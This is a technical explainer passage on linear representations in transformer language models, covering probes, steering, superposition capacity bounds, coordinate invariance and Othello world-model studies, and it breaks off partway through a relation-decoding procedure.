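# Linear structure in language models: how concepts are extracted and combined, and what this shows about what a model knows

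## What a language model's internal vectors are

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Between input and output, the model holds only long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. They have found so often that properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of those numbers that much of the field now relies on this pattern. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples, including the sentiment of a film review, the gender of a noun, the latitude of a city and the state of the board in a game of Othello. Following a sentence through a transformer, the usual design for language models, helps explain what "direction" means here and why a network might store properties this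 way.

### One sentence through a transformer

A language model given the unfinished sentence "The red circle is" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A large table of learned numbers has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This row is the token's embedding, the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the token starts with. The token's vector keeps the same length, *d*, throughout the model, which is a few hundred in some small models and tens of thousands in large ones. If each of the four words is one token, the sentence begins as four vectors, one for each position.

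The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The paper compares the stream to a communication channel, or a memory, because it does no processing and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative. The paper studies toy models with at most two layers, but transformers of any size have this additive structure, and the experiments in *Weight Patching* (2026) still rely on it. Researchers call the content of the stream at one layer and one position an activation, which is a single vector of *d* numbers.

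Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head does the following for the current position *i*:

- It computes a weight for every position up to and including *i*. The weight depends on how well a "query" computed from the current vector matches a "key" computed from the vector at the other position, and the weights add up to one.
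- It takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, passes it through a learned matrix *M*, and adds the outcome to the stream at *i*: output = *M*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ).

At "circle", a head might put most of its weight on "red". Its output then adds information about redness to the stream at "circle", which began as just the embedding of that word. A head can't read from later positions, so the stream at "red" never receives anything about the circle. A head also works in a much smaller space than the full stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate parts of the stream without interfering with each other.

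The second part is the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; some authors write "feed-forward network"). It treats each position on its own. In the notation of linear algebra it is MLP(*x*) = *B* · *g*(*A* · *x*), where *A* and *B* are learned matrices. Multiplying by *A* turns the activation into a longer list, typically four times as long as *d*. The function *g* then changes each entry separately; the simplest choice keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. *B* maps the list back to *d* numbers, which the model adds to the stream. The entries after *g* are the layer's neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each neuron as a pattern detector with a fixed output: the better the incoming activation matches the neuron's weights, the more of its own output vector it adds. *g* is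 the only step in the MLP that is not linear. (Transformers also rescale the vector before each read, a step called layer normalisation, which makes the arithmetic a little less clean than this.)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum, with one contribution from each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding.

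### Directions

Reading a property off an activation takes one operation, the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A concept, or feature, is a property of the input that may be present or have a value. Suppose activations had only two entries (*d* = 2), and the concept "red" added the vector *r* = (0.6, 0.8) to the activation whenever it was present, while "circle" added *c* = (0.8, −0.6). A red circle would then give the activation (1.4, 0.2).

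We can tell whether the thing is red from the dot product of its activation with *r*, which is 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1, but not from 1.4 or 0.2 alone. For a circle that is not red, the activation is (0.8, −0.6) and the dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Since *r* has length 1, the dot product is also how far the activation extends along *r*. Multiplying *r* by this distance gives the projection of the activation onto *r*, which is the part of the activation that lies along the red direction.

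The toy case works neatly because *r* and *c* are at right angles, so neither affects the reading of the other. Two dimensions have room for only two such directions. A real model probably has to represent far more than *d* concepts. The leading idea about how it does this, superposition, is that it uses directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes small reading errors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had already pointed to this crowding, noting that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

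*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines linear representation precisely. A feature is any function that takes a text and returns a number, such as 1 if the text is a question and 0 if it is not. Its value depends only on the text, and it exists whether or not any model represents it. Under linear representation, the activation is *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ, where the *z*'s are the values of the features and each *a* is a fixed representation vector, the direction of that feature. The features may be very complicated functions of the words, because only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

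*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason why a network might represent concepts as directions. A neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which is a dot product between the activation and the neuron's weights. If "red" lies along a direction, a neuron with suitable weights can pick it out in a single step.

A model could instead store red so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both mean red, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both mean not red. Whatever a neuron's weights, its totals for the two red points would be exact opposites, as would its totals for the other two, so no threshold could separate the red points from the others. The vector would still contain the information, but the network would need an extra layer to extract it. Elhage and colleagues offer the intuition that such storage is generally inefficient. This explains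 why training might favour directions, but not how often it does. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists exceptions, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

### Extraction and composition

A later layer, or a researcher with access to the activations, can extract one concept from a vector that holds many, or compose several of them. Extraction means reading the value of a single concept, such as whether there is something red. Composition means computing something that depends on several concepts together, such as whether there is a red circle.

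How a network stores features determines which combinations of them a later neuron can select. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this with an old set of examples from neuroscience, in which a few units must represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a network could use one unit for each of the 16 pairs. It could also use one unit for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, and activate two of them for each object. The eight-unit code is smaller and easier to understand, but it can't distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, because both scenes activate the units for red, blue, square and circle. The 16-unit code distinguishes them. It also lets a later neuron select black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, which no weighted sum of the eight units can do.

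A probe for "red" would succeed on both codes. On the 16-unit code, it would add up the units for red circles, red squares and so on. Olah doubts that this code has a "red" feature at all, so being able to extract a concept does not show how the network stores it.

Models also combine concepts in several ways. An activation may just hold two concepts as a sum (addition). A unit may respond only when both concepts are present (conjunction). The model may record which property belongs to which object, such as that the circle is red and the square is blue, which researchers call binding. It may also chain facts. To name the capital of the country whose flag is a red disc on white, it has to get from the flag to Japan, which the question doesn't mention, and then from Japan to Tokyo.

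### How researchers find and test directions

Researchers most often extract concepts with a linear probe. They run a trained model on labeled examples (red, not red), save the activations, and fit a simple classifier to find the direction that most clearly separates the two groups. The model itself does not change. A sentence has one activation per token, so they must also choose one or combine several. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) varies both this choice and the method of finding the direction.

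A cruder way to get a direction is to take the mean activation over examples with the concept and subtract the mean over examples without it. In the toy model above, this difference is exactly *r* if the two sets are the same on average in every other respect. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applies the method to 1,036 concepts, using pairs of stories that express a concept and its opposite. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes the activation for a single word, such as "Jupiter", and subtracts the average over a set of baseline words.

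Steering uses such a vector to change what the model does. Adding *r* to the activation of a circle that is not red gives (0.8 + 0.6, −0.6 + 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2), the activation of a red circle, and the later layers then compute with this new activation. Steering works much less cleanly in practice, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it "often brittle and unreliable".

Activation patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input, to see whether the model's answer changes. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The red circle is" and saves the activation at "circle", then runs it on "The blue circle is", then repeats the second run with the saved activation pasted in. If the model now continues as though the circle were red, the later layers were using information from the saved activation. Researchers usually repeat the swap over many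 components to find the ones that a behaviour depends on, and the method is also called causal tracing (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024).

These methods all start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and how to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of them. The researcher then works out which texts activate each vector. Templeton and colleagues used this method in 2024 to find a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. The method has the advantage of needing no labels, but when labels exist, a simple difference of averages can beat it at detecting concepts and at steering, according to a 2025 benchmark that *From Stories to Features* cites.

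### One name for several claims

Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers never state the hypothesis formally. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one possible formal version, in which an activation is a sum with one vector per concept. Garg and colleagues use a similar definition. Other authors mean different things by the phrase, and Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that it is "not one hypothesis but a family of claims". Depending on the version, a concept may correspond to a constant shift between pairs of activations, a dot product may recover the concept's value, the whole activation may be a sum of feature directions, or the concept may fill a plane or some larger subspace, so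 that no single direction captures it.

These claims are easy to confuse because a steering vector and a probe vector are both lists of *d* numbers, and in the toy model they are the same list. Yao and colleagues show that the two lists match only because of the choice of coordinates. Suppose someone doubles the second coordinate of every activation and halves the matching weights in the next layer. Layer normalisation aside, the model computes exactly what it did before. The vector that "red" adds is now (0.6, 1.6), but the probe that reads red correctly is (0.6, 0.4). On the new red-circle activation, (1.4, 0.4), this probe gives 0.84 + 0.16 = 1, as it should, while the old probe gives 1.16. So the direction to add and the direction to measure along can differ without any change in the model's behaviour.

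Lee and colleagues also propose splitting the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that a model forms an activation from which a concept can be read, and the second is that its later layers use the concept to produce the answer. A probe that reads "red" from the activation at "circle" supports the first claim but is not, by itself, evidence for the second. They also object to the common weak version of the hypothesis, that *some* features are directions, because finding a feature that is not a direction would not refute it. They propose testing one feature at a time, naming the model, the layer and the set of texts.

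## Being stored linearly and being readable linearly

When the coordinates changed at the end of the last section, the vector that "red" added to the activation and the vector that read it back became two different lists of numbers. Garg and colleagues build on this difference by separating a claim about how a model writes concepts into an activation from a claim about how a later layer or a researcher can read them out. They work out how many dimensions each requires, and find that reading requires many more than writing.

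### One set of vectors for writing, another for reading

Suppose a model stores *m* concepts in an activation with *d* entries. The vector *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₘ) lists the concepts' values for a text, and the columns of a matrix *A* are the concepts' representation vectors. Linear representation is the claim that the activation equals *Az*.

Linear accessibility is the claim that every concept *i* also has a probe vector *b*ᵢ whose dot product with the activation is within a small error ε of *z*ᵢ, for every text in some chosen set. If the probe vectors are the columns of a second matrix *B*, which need not equal *A*, the claim becomes *B*ᵀ*Az* ≈ *z*.

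Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), and a text has a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1. The activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Taking its dot product with the probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recovers the two values exactly, since 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Its dot product with the cat vector is 2.6, which includes 0.6 from the happy vector.

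| Vector to measure along | Response to one unit of "cat" | Response to one unit of "happy" | Reading on (2.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75), the cat probe | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1.25), the happy probe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), cat's representation vector | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8), happy's representation vector | 0.6 | 1 | 2.2 |

The extra 0.6 in the third row comes from "happy", which has value 1 in this text and overlaps with the cat vector by 0.6. Garg and colleagues call this interference. Multiplying out the dot product gives it in general:

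*b*ᵢ · *Az* = *z*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ · *a*ᵢ) + the sum over all other concepts *j* of *z*ⱼ(*b*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ)

A good probe vector therefore has a dot product near 1 with its own concept's representation vector and near 0 with every other concept's. The representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are far from orthogonal, but each concept can still be read without interference from the other, because the cat probe is orthogonal to the "happy" representation vector and the happy probe is orthogonal to the "cat" representation vector.

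This stops working if a third concept, "asleep", adds (0, 1) in the same plane. A cat probe without interference would have to be at right angles to both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. The activation is still exactly *Az*, so linear representation holds, but no choice of *B* reads all three concepts correctly. The same happens whenever *m* is larger than *d*. *B*ᵀ*A* is then an *m* × *m* matrix of rank at most *d*, so it can't be the identity matrix, and the interference can at best be small.

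A concept that no linear probe reads accurately may still be easy to read with a nonlinear method. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with two concepts stored in a single dimension. Each is either on or off, and the activation is the sum of +1 if the first is on and −1 if the second is on. Setting negative activations to zero recovers the first concept, and flipping the sign before doing so recovers the second. This fails only when both are on and cancel out. If each is on in 1% of texts, independently, the method accounts for about 99% of the variation in each concept. The best linear reading accounts for half, however rare the concepts are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored a concept.

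Some information lost in storage cannot be recovered by any decoding method. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store the colours red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) then lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each point corresponds to only one mixture, but the code can no longer represent salmon or white.

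### How many concepts fit

Capacity therefore depends on *k*, the number of concepts active at once. Most concepts are irrelevant to any given text, so *k* should be far smaller than *m*.

If the decoder can be any procedure, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. This comes from compressed sensing, where Candès, Tao, Donoho and others proved the main results in 2006. Of all the lists of values that could have produced the activation, their decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For suitable matrices *A*, and random ones usually qualify, that list is exactly *z*. The formula makes intuitive sense because *k* log(*m*/*k*) is roughly the amount of information needed to say which *k* of the *m* concepts are active.

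Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough for a linear decoder, and that one proportional to (*k*²/log *k*) × log(*m*/*k*) is necessary. The two formulas nearly match, so the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of *k*, the number of active concepts. Going from 10 active concepts to 20 multiplies *k*² log *m* by four, while *k* log(*m*/*k*) only about doubles. The total number of concepts, *m*, matters much less. Going from one million to two million raises *k*² log *m* by 5%. For a fixed *k*, the number of concepts that a layer can store and read linearly therefore grows exponentially with its width, which supports the idea of superposition.

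The proof that *k*² log *m* is enough is short:

- Choose every entry of every representation vector by a coin flip, as either +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*. Every vector then has length exactly 1.
- The dot product of two such vectors is the average of *d* coin flips, so it is close to zero. The chance that it exceeds a limit μ in size is at most 2 exp(−*d*μ²/2), by a standard inequality (Hoeffding's).
- There are fewer than *m*²/2 pairs. Once *d* is above 4 ln(*m*)/μ², the chance that any pair at all exceeds the limit is below 1, so a set of vectors with no such pair must exist.
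- Use each vector as its own probe. If at most *k* concepts are active and no value is larger than 1, the interference is at most *k*μ. Setting μ = ε/*k* keeps it within ε and gives *d* = 4*k*² ln(*m*)/ε².

The square comes from the last two steps. With *k* concepts active, each overlap has to be *k* times smaller, and the number of dimensions needed grows with the square of *k*. For a million concepts, 10 of them active and an error of at most 0.5, the recipe needs about 22,000 dimensions, which is within the range of large models. With 20 active, it needs about 88,000, which is outside that range.

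The other half of the proof must rule out every possible choice of *A* and *B*, which is harder because representation vectors may overlap freely. Garg and colleagues look at the table *B*ᵀ*A*, which contains every probe's response to every concept. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most *d*. Alon showed in 2003 that a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if *d* is too small, some off-diagonal entry is larger than ε/*k*.

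One such entry shifts a reading by only a little more than ε/*k*, so a contradiction needs *k* of them in the same row, all with the same sign. The proof applies Alon's theorem to every group of *m*/(4*k* + 1) concepts, which shows that each group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2*k* concepts. At least *k* of these shift its reading in the same direction, and a text in which exactly *k* of those concepts are active produces an error above ε.

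A neuron takes a dot product, adds a constant and applies the function *g*. Garg and colleagues show that the last two steps don't change how the number of dimensions needed grows. If such a neuron can separate texts that have a concept from texts that don't, so can a plain dot product with a threshold, which also needs nearly *k*² dimensions. They leave open what a decoder with two layers could do.

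All of these bounds cover the worst case, in which the *k* active concepts may be the combination that is hardest to read. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared this with random combinations, where every concept is on or off independently and with the same probability. They read each concept by taking a dot product, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. In the worst case, about √*d* concepts can be active before the reading fails, which matches the quadratic growth of *d* with *k* in the bounds. With random combinations, the limit is about *d*/log *m*, ignoring constants, so *d* grows like *k* log *m*, nearly the same as for an unrestricted decoder. Most of the quadratic growth therefore comes from requiring the reading to work for every combination.

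It is hard to say which figure is closer to a real model's situation. Concepts in real text are not independent, and a story about a cat is likely to mention fur and mice as well. Shi and colleagues point out that correlation can make storage easier or harder, since concepts that rarely occur together can share a dimension with little interference, while concepts that often do may need separating. Olah also sees a trade-off between superposition and composition, which matters more for combining concepts than for storing them. The theorems describe the best possible arrangement of vectors, but they do not show that training finds it, or that a model with room for a million concepts has a million of them. The next layer also has a limited number of neurons, each of which can take only one reading, so it must leave most of what the previous layer makes available unread.

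### What the two vectors have to do with each other

In the coin-flip construction, each concept's representation vector is also its probe vector. Garg and colleagues also give a construction at the opposite extreme. They start from vectors *c*₁, …, *c*ₘ, *p* and *q*, all nearly perpendicular to one another. Concept *i* gets the representation vector *c*ᵢ + λ*p* and the probe vector *c*ᵢ + λ*q*, for some large number λ.

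With λ = 10, the cosine between any two representation vectors is about 0.99, so they all point in nearly the same direction. The probe vectors also nearly align with one another. But the cosine between a concept's representation vector and its probe vector is only about 0.01. The probes can still read the concepts because they are nearly perpendicular to *p*, the part that all representation vectors share. This construction needs extra dimensions and vectors about ten times as long. If both kinds of vector must have length 1 and the error must shrink to zero, each concept's two vectors must coincide, and the vectors of different concepts must be at right angles.

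A sparse autoencoder learns two sets of weights, one for reading a feature from an activation and one for rebuilding the activation from it. Researchers have disagreed about which set gives the feature's true direction, but on this account a feature has both directions. It also follows that a high cosine between two concepts' representation vectors does not show that one concept interferes with reading the other. Long probe vectors have a disadvantage in practice, because an activation also contains things other than the concepts being considered. If these are equally strong in all directions, they add an error to the reading that is proportional to the probe's length. Fitting a probe to noisy activations may therefore produce a shorter probe that allows some interference.

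Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) reached a similar distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* by studying how a model chooses its next word. The unembedding contains one fixed vector for each word, and a word's probability is proportional to the exponential of the dot product between its vector and the final activation, or context vector. A concept can have a direction in the space of word vectors or in the space of context vectors.

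On the output side, a concept's direction is the difference between word vectors that differ only in that concept, such as "queen" minus "king" or "woman" minus "man". If all these differences are parallel, their shared direction is a probe. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are the context vector's dot product with "queen" minus "king", so measuring the context vector along this direction shows which gender the model is about to produce. A probe fitted to data may point in a different direction. If most French text in the data were about men, for instance, a gender probe could also pick up French, while a difference between word vectors would not.

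On the input side, the direction is the difference between the context vectors of sentences such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding this direction to a context vector, which is called steering, makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and leaves the odds of "king" against the French "roi" unchanged. The proof relies on the condition, described earlier, that a concept's input-side direction has a positive dot product with its own output-side direction and a zero dot product with the output-side directions of concepts that can vary independently of it.

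In the cat and happy example, a concept's probe vector and representation vector can be the same after a change of coordinates. If we replace every activation by its two probe readings, "cat" becomes (1, 0), "happy" becomes (0, 1) and the text's activation becomes (2, 1). Park and colleagues do the equivalent for a language model by changing the rule for measuring angles, so that concepts that can vary freely of each other are at right angles. They estimate the rule from how word vectors vary across the vocabulary, assuming that knowing a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, they used the rule to turn output-side directions into steering vectors. This is useful because pairs of sentences that differ in exactly one respect are hard to find. But the rule cannot be exact for a model in superposition, because *d* dimensions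 have room for only *d* directions at right angles, however angles are measured.

### Where the linear structure comes from

Elhage and colleagues expected models to represent concepts as directions because the next layer can read a direction in one step. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) instead derives these directions from training a model to predict the next word. In the paper's simplified model of language, a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and each word stands for one complete combination of concept values. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen".

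Their first argument concerns texts that leave a concept, such as gender, open. Suppose that in all such texts the model gives "queen" over "king" the same odds as "woman" over "man". The log of each of these odds is the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two words' vectors. So "queen" minus "king" has the same dot product as "woman" minus "man" with every such context vector, and the two differences must agree in all the directions that these context vectors span. The premise holds when concepts are independent in the training data, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strict requirement in general.

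The second argument does not depend on such a match and uses texts that settle the concept. After a text that shows the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" should be close to zero. A probability that comes from an exponential never reaches zero, so training keeps stretching the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen". Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that under these conditions gradient descent, the standard training method, turns a vector towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, so the differences for all word pairs end up parallel.

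In simulations with three to seven concepts, difference vectors for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1, both among output vectors and between output and input vectors. In LLaMA-2, the direction from French to Spanish sentences had higher cosines with word-level directions for languages than with those for verb forms, but these cosines were much lower than in the simulations. The proof about gradient descent covers a small part of the training problem. It applies to one concept at a time and, in its basic form, holds the context vectors fixed.

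Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, point out that real networks seldom become perfectly linear in this sense. An image network they trained on coloured shapes first became more linear, then less, and levelled off well short of perfect. To explain such changes, they derived exact formulas for a simple network without the function *g*, trained on two concepts, shape and colour. They took the vector from circles to squares among red things and the corresponding vector among blue things, and tracked the cosine between the two during training. A cosine of 1 means that shape has the same direction whatever the colour. The lower the cosine, the worse a shape probe fitted to red things does on blue ones.

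The end point depends on the training data. Let ν be the strength of the pattern that mixes shape and colour (red squares and blue circles against blue squares and red circles) divided by the strength of the pattern for shape alone. Both the inputs and the targets that the network learns to produce have such a ratio, and the final cosine is

(1 − √(ν_input × ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input × ν_target))

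If both ratios are 0.25, the final cosine is 0.6. If either ratio is zero, the cosine is 1, which explains why classifiers with clean labels are so linear. Yang and colleagues note that next-word prediction has noisier targets, since many words can follow a given text. They also found that the cosine can rise above its final value during training, and that with very small starting weights it can stay near 1 for so long that it looks permanent. Extra layers help if the targets are more linear than the inputs.

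The function *g* reduces linearity. Yang and colleagues prove that, for two common choices of *g* and assuming very wide layers, applying *g* never increases the cosine. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, by removing *g* from one MLP layer just before the activations they measured. The cosine rose for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. Probes carried over to new cases at least as well for 17 of the 18, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

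These explanations don't yet cover the middle layers of large transformers, where most probing happens. Jiang and colleagues' theory concerns the final vector and treats contexts as entries in a lookup table, so it doesn't explain how earlier layers compute that vector. Yang and colleagues analyze the hidden layers, but only for two concepts and mostly without *g*. Their results make it likely that linear structure is common and a matter of degree, but give no reason to expect it for every concept. Some concepts have a circular or curved arrangement instead.

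### Which results survive a change of coordinates

Both groups measure linearity with cosines, so the argument by Yao and colleagues that the hypothesis is a family of claims has practical consequences here. The doubled coordinate in the red-circle example was a special case of multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix *T*. Under any such change, representation vectors are also multiplied by *T*, but probe vectors must be multiplied by the inverse of its transpose. Yao and colleagues prove that no method of converting probes into representation vectors respects every such change unless one first chooses how to measure lengths and angles. They consider a claim about a direction incomplete until it states what kind of object the direction is, how the researcher obtained it, what property it should have, and which changes of coordinates leave the claim intact.

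Interference stays the same when the coordinates change, because the changes to *A* and *B* cancel out in *B*ᵀ*A*. The cosine between representation vectors can change. "Cat" and "happy" had a cosine of 0.6 in the original coordinates and 0 after the change to probe readings, although the activation held exactly the same information. A cosine of 1 between two difference vectors stays 1, because parallel vectors stay parallel, but a cosine of 0.6 may be partly an effect of the coordinates.

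Comparing input-side with output-side directions is even more delicate, because a change of coordinates that leaves the model's predictions the same can remove even perfect alignment between them. Jiang and colleagues accept this, but argue that gradient descent favours coordinates in which the two sides align. Researchers can use this alignment, but it results from training, and another network with the same outputs need not share it.

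How freely one can change a model's vectors without changing its outputs depends on the part of the model. Inside an attention head, one can rescale or mix the entries of the query vectors and undo this in the key vectors without changing any output. Yao and colleagues therefore conclude that ordinary cosines there describe the weights and not the function the model computes. This particular freedom does not affect the residual stream, where most research on directions is done. Even there, the same vector can be used to support two different claims. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Arditi and colleagues of the direction behind a model's refusals. One experiment in the study adds the vector at its full length, and another removes everything that lies along it, so the vector's length makes no difference. Both interventions worked, but the first supports a claim about a vector with a particular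 length, and the second supports a claim about a direction only.

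## Extracting one concept

A change of coordinates alters the numbers in a probe vector but not its purpose, which is to get the value of one concept from an activation that holds many. A reader is any procedure that takes an activation and returns a result. It extracts concept *i* if its result changes when *z*ᵢ changes and stays the same, or nearly the same, when any other value changes. The cat probe (1, −0.75) meets both conditions, but the cat representation vector (1, 0), used as a reader, meets only the first because its result also changes with "happy".

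The second condition is harder to check because a researcher has to vary the other concepts while holding this one fixed, and a ready-made test set may not include that variation. If nearly all the red things in the test set are circles, a probe for circles will score well as a probe for red.

The definition doesn't require the reader to be linear or the result to be a single number. Sometimes the text determines the concept's value, and the reader is a probe with fixed weights. For example, a list of moves determines whether a square on a game board holds a black disc. At other times the activation represents an entity with many attributes, such as Miles Davis, who played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. The reader then needs a relation, such as "plays the instrument", and should return only the attribute that the relation specifies.

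*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses next-word prediction to derive what a probe should return when the text leaves a concept uncertain. Under its assumptions, the final activation is approximately a weighted sum of log probabilities, with one term for each possible value of each concept, plus a constant vector. A perfect reading for "past tense" would be the logarithm of the probability that the text is in the past tense, which is 0 when the model is certain that it is and becomes more negative as the past tense becomes less likely. A sparse autoencoder instead uses 0 for a concept that is absent. The proof assumes that the text almost completely determines every concept, so it applies least to uncertain cases, where this difference would matter most.

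### Black or white, mine or yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a row of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can change colour many times in a game. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations, to continue lists of moves such as "E3" and "F4". The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second model, trained without any games that opened with C5, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

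Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations represent the board by training a linear probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% on a network with random weights, so training had added little that a linear probe could find. Two-layer nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model does represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

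Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. Their linear probes classified each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), regardless of its colour.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest layer measured | Accuracy at the best layer |
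|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Arithmetic explains the gap between the first and third rows. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is "mine" when *c* and *t* have the same sign, so the value of "mine" is *m* = *c* × *t*. If the network adds *m* times some vector *v* to the activation, a black disc adds +*v* on Black's turns and −*v* on White's, and these contributions cancel out over a whole game.

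Recovering the colour requires computing *c* = *m* × *t*. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* can do that, because black and white are arranged in the same way as the cases that no single neuron could separate in the earlier example of the colour red. The 75% accuracy is also about what we should expect. Roughly half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognises the empty squares and guesses the colour of the others would be right about 50% + 25% of the time.

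The nonlinear probe could succeed because its extra layer can do the multiplication. Its high accuracy showed that the activation determined the colours, but not whether the network or the probe had computed them. The rules treat both colours alike, so the network only needs to represent which discs belong to the player who moves next. The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict colour, which the network did not need, rather than the closely related concept of ownership, which it represented linearly. Linear probes may fail on other models for the same reason.

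A researcher who tries enough labels may eventually find one that a linear probe can read, so Nanda and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changed the model's predictions. They added the "mine" or "yours" probe vector for one square at every layer and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change. Li and colleagues' earlier method, which adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board, gave 0.12. So the later layers use this direction, at least for the most part. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes settled on the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are left, it may have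 a shortcut that doesn't need the full board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, though the error rate was 3% to 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Concerned that probes can pick up accidental correlations, Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether a linear map could align the activations of two separately trained models. They report up to 99% accuracy, even without information about which activations belonged to the same position. This makes it unlikely that the structure is an accident of one network. It is weaker evidence that the shared structure is the board, since the models could have something else in common, such as a representation of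 how often each move occurs.

### One linear map for each relation

An Othello board has 64 squares, and a researcher can train a probe for each of them. Facts about people and places would need a separate probe for every instrument, city and employer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, instead looked for one linear map per relation that takes an entity's activation to the activation from which the model predicts the answer. They did not train the map on examples of right answers. They calculated it from the model's own derivatives, as follows for "plays the instrument":

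1. Run the model on "Miles Davis plays the". Save *s*, the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and *o*, the activation at the last token of the prompt after the final layer, which the unembedding turns into "trumpet".
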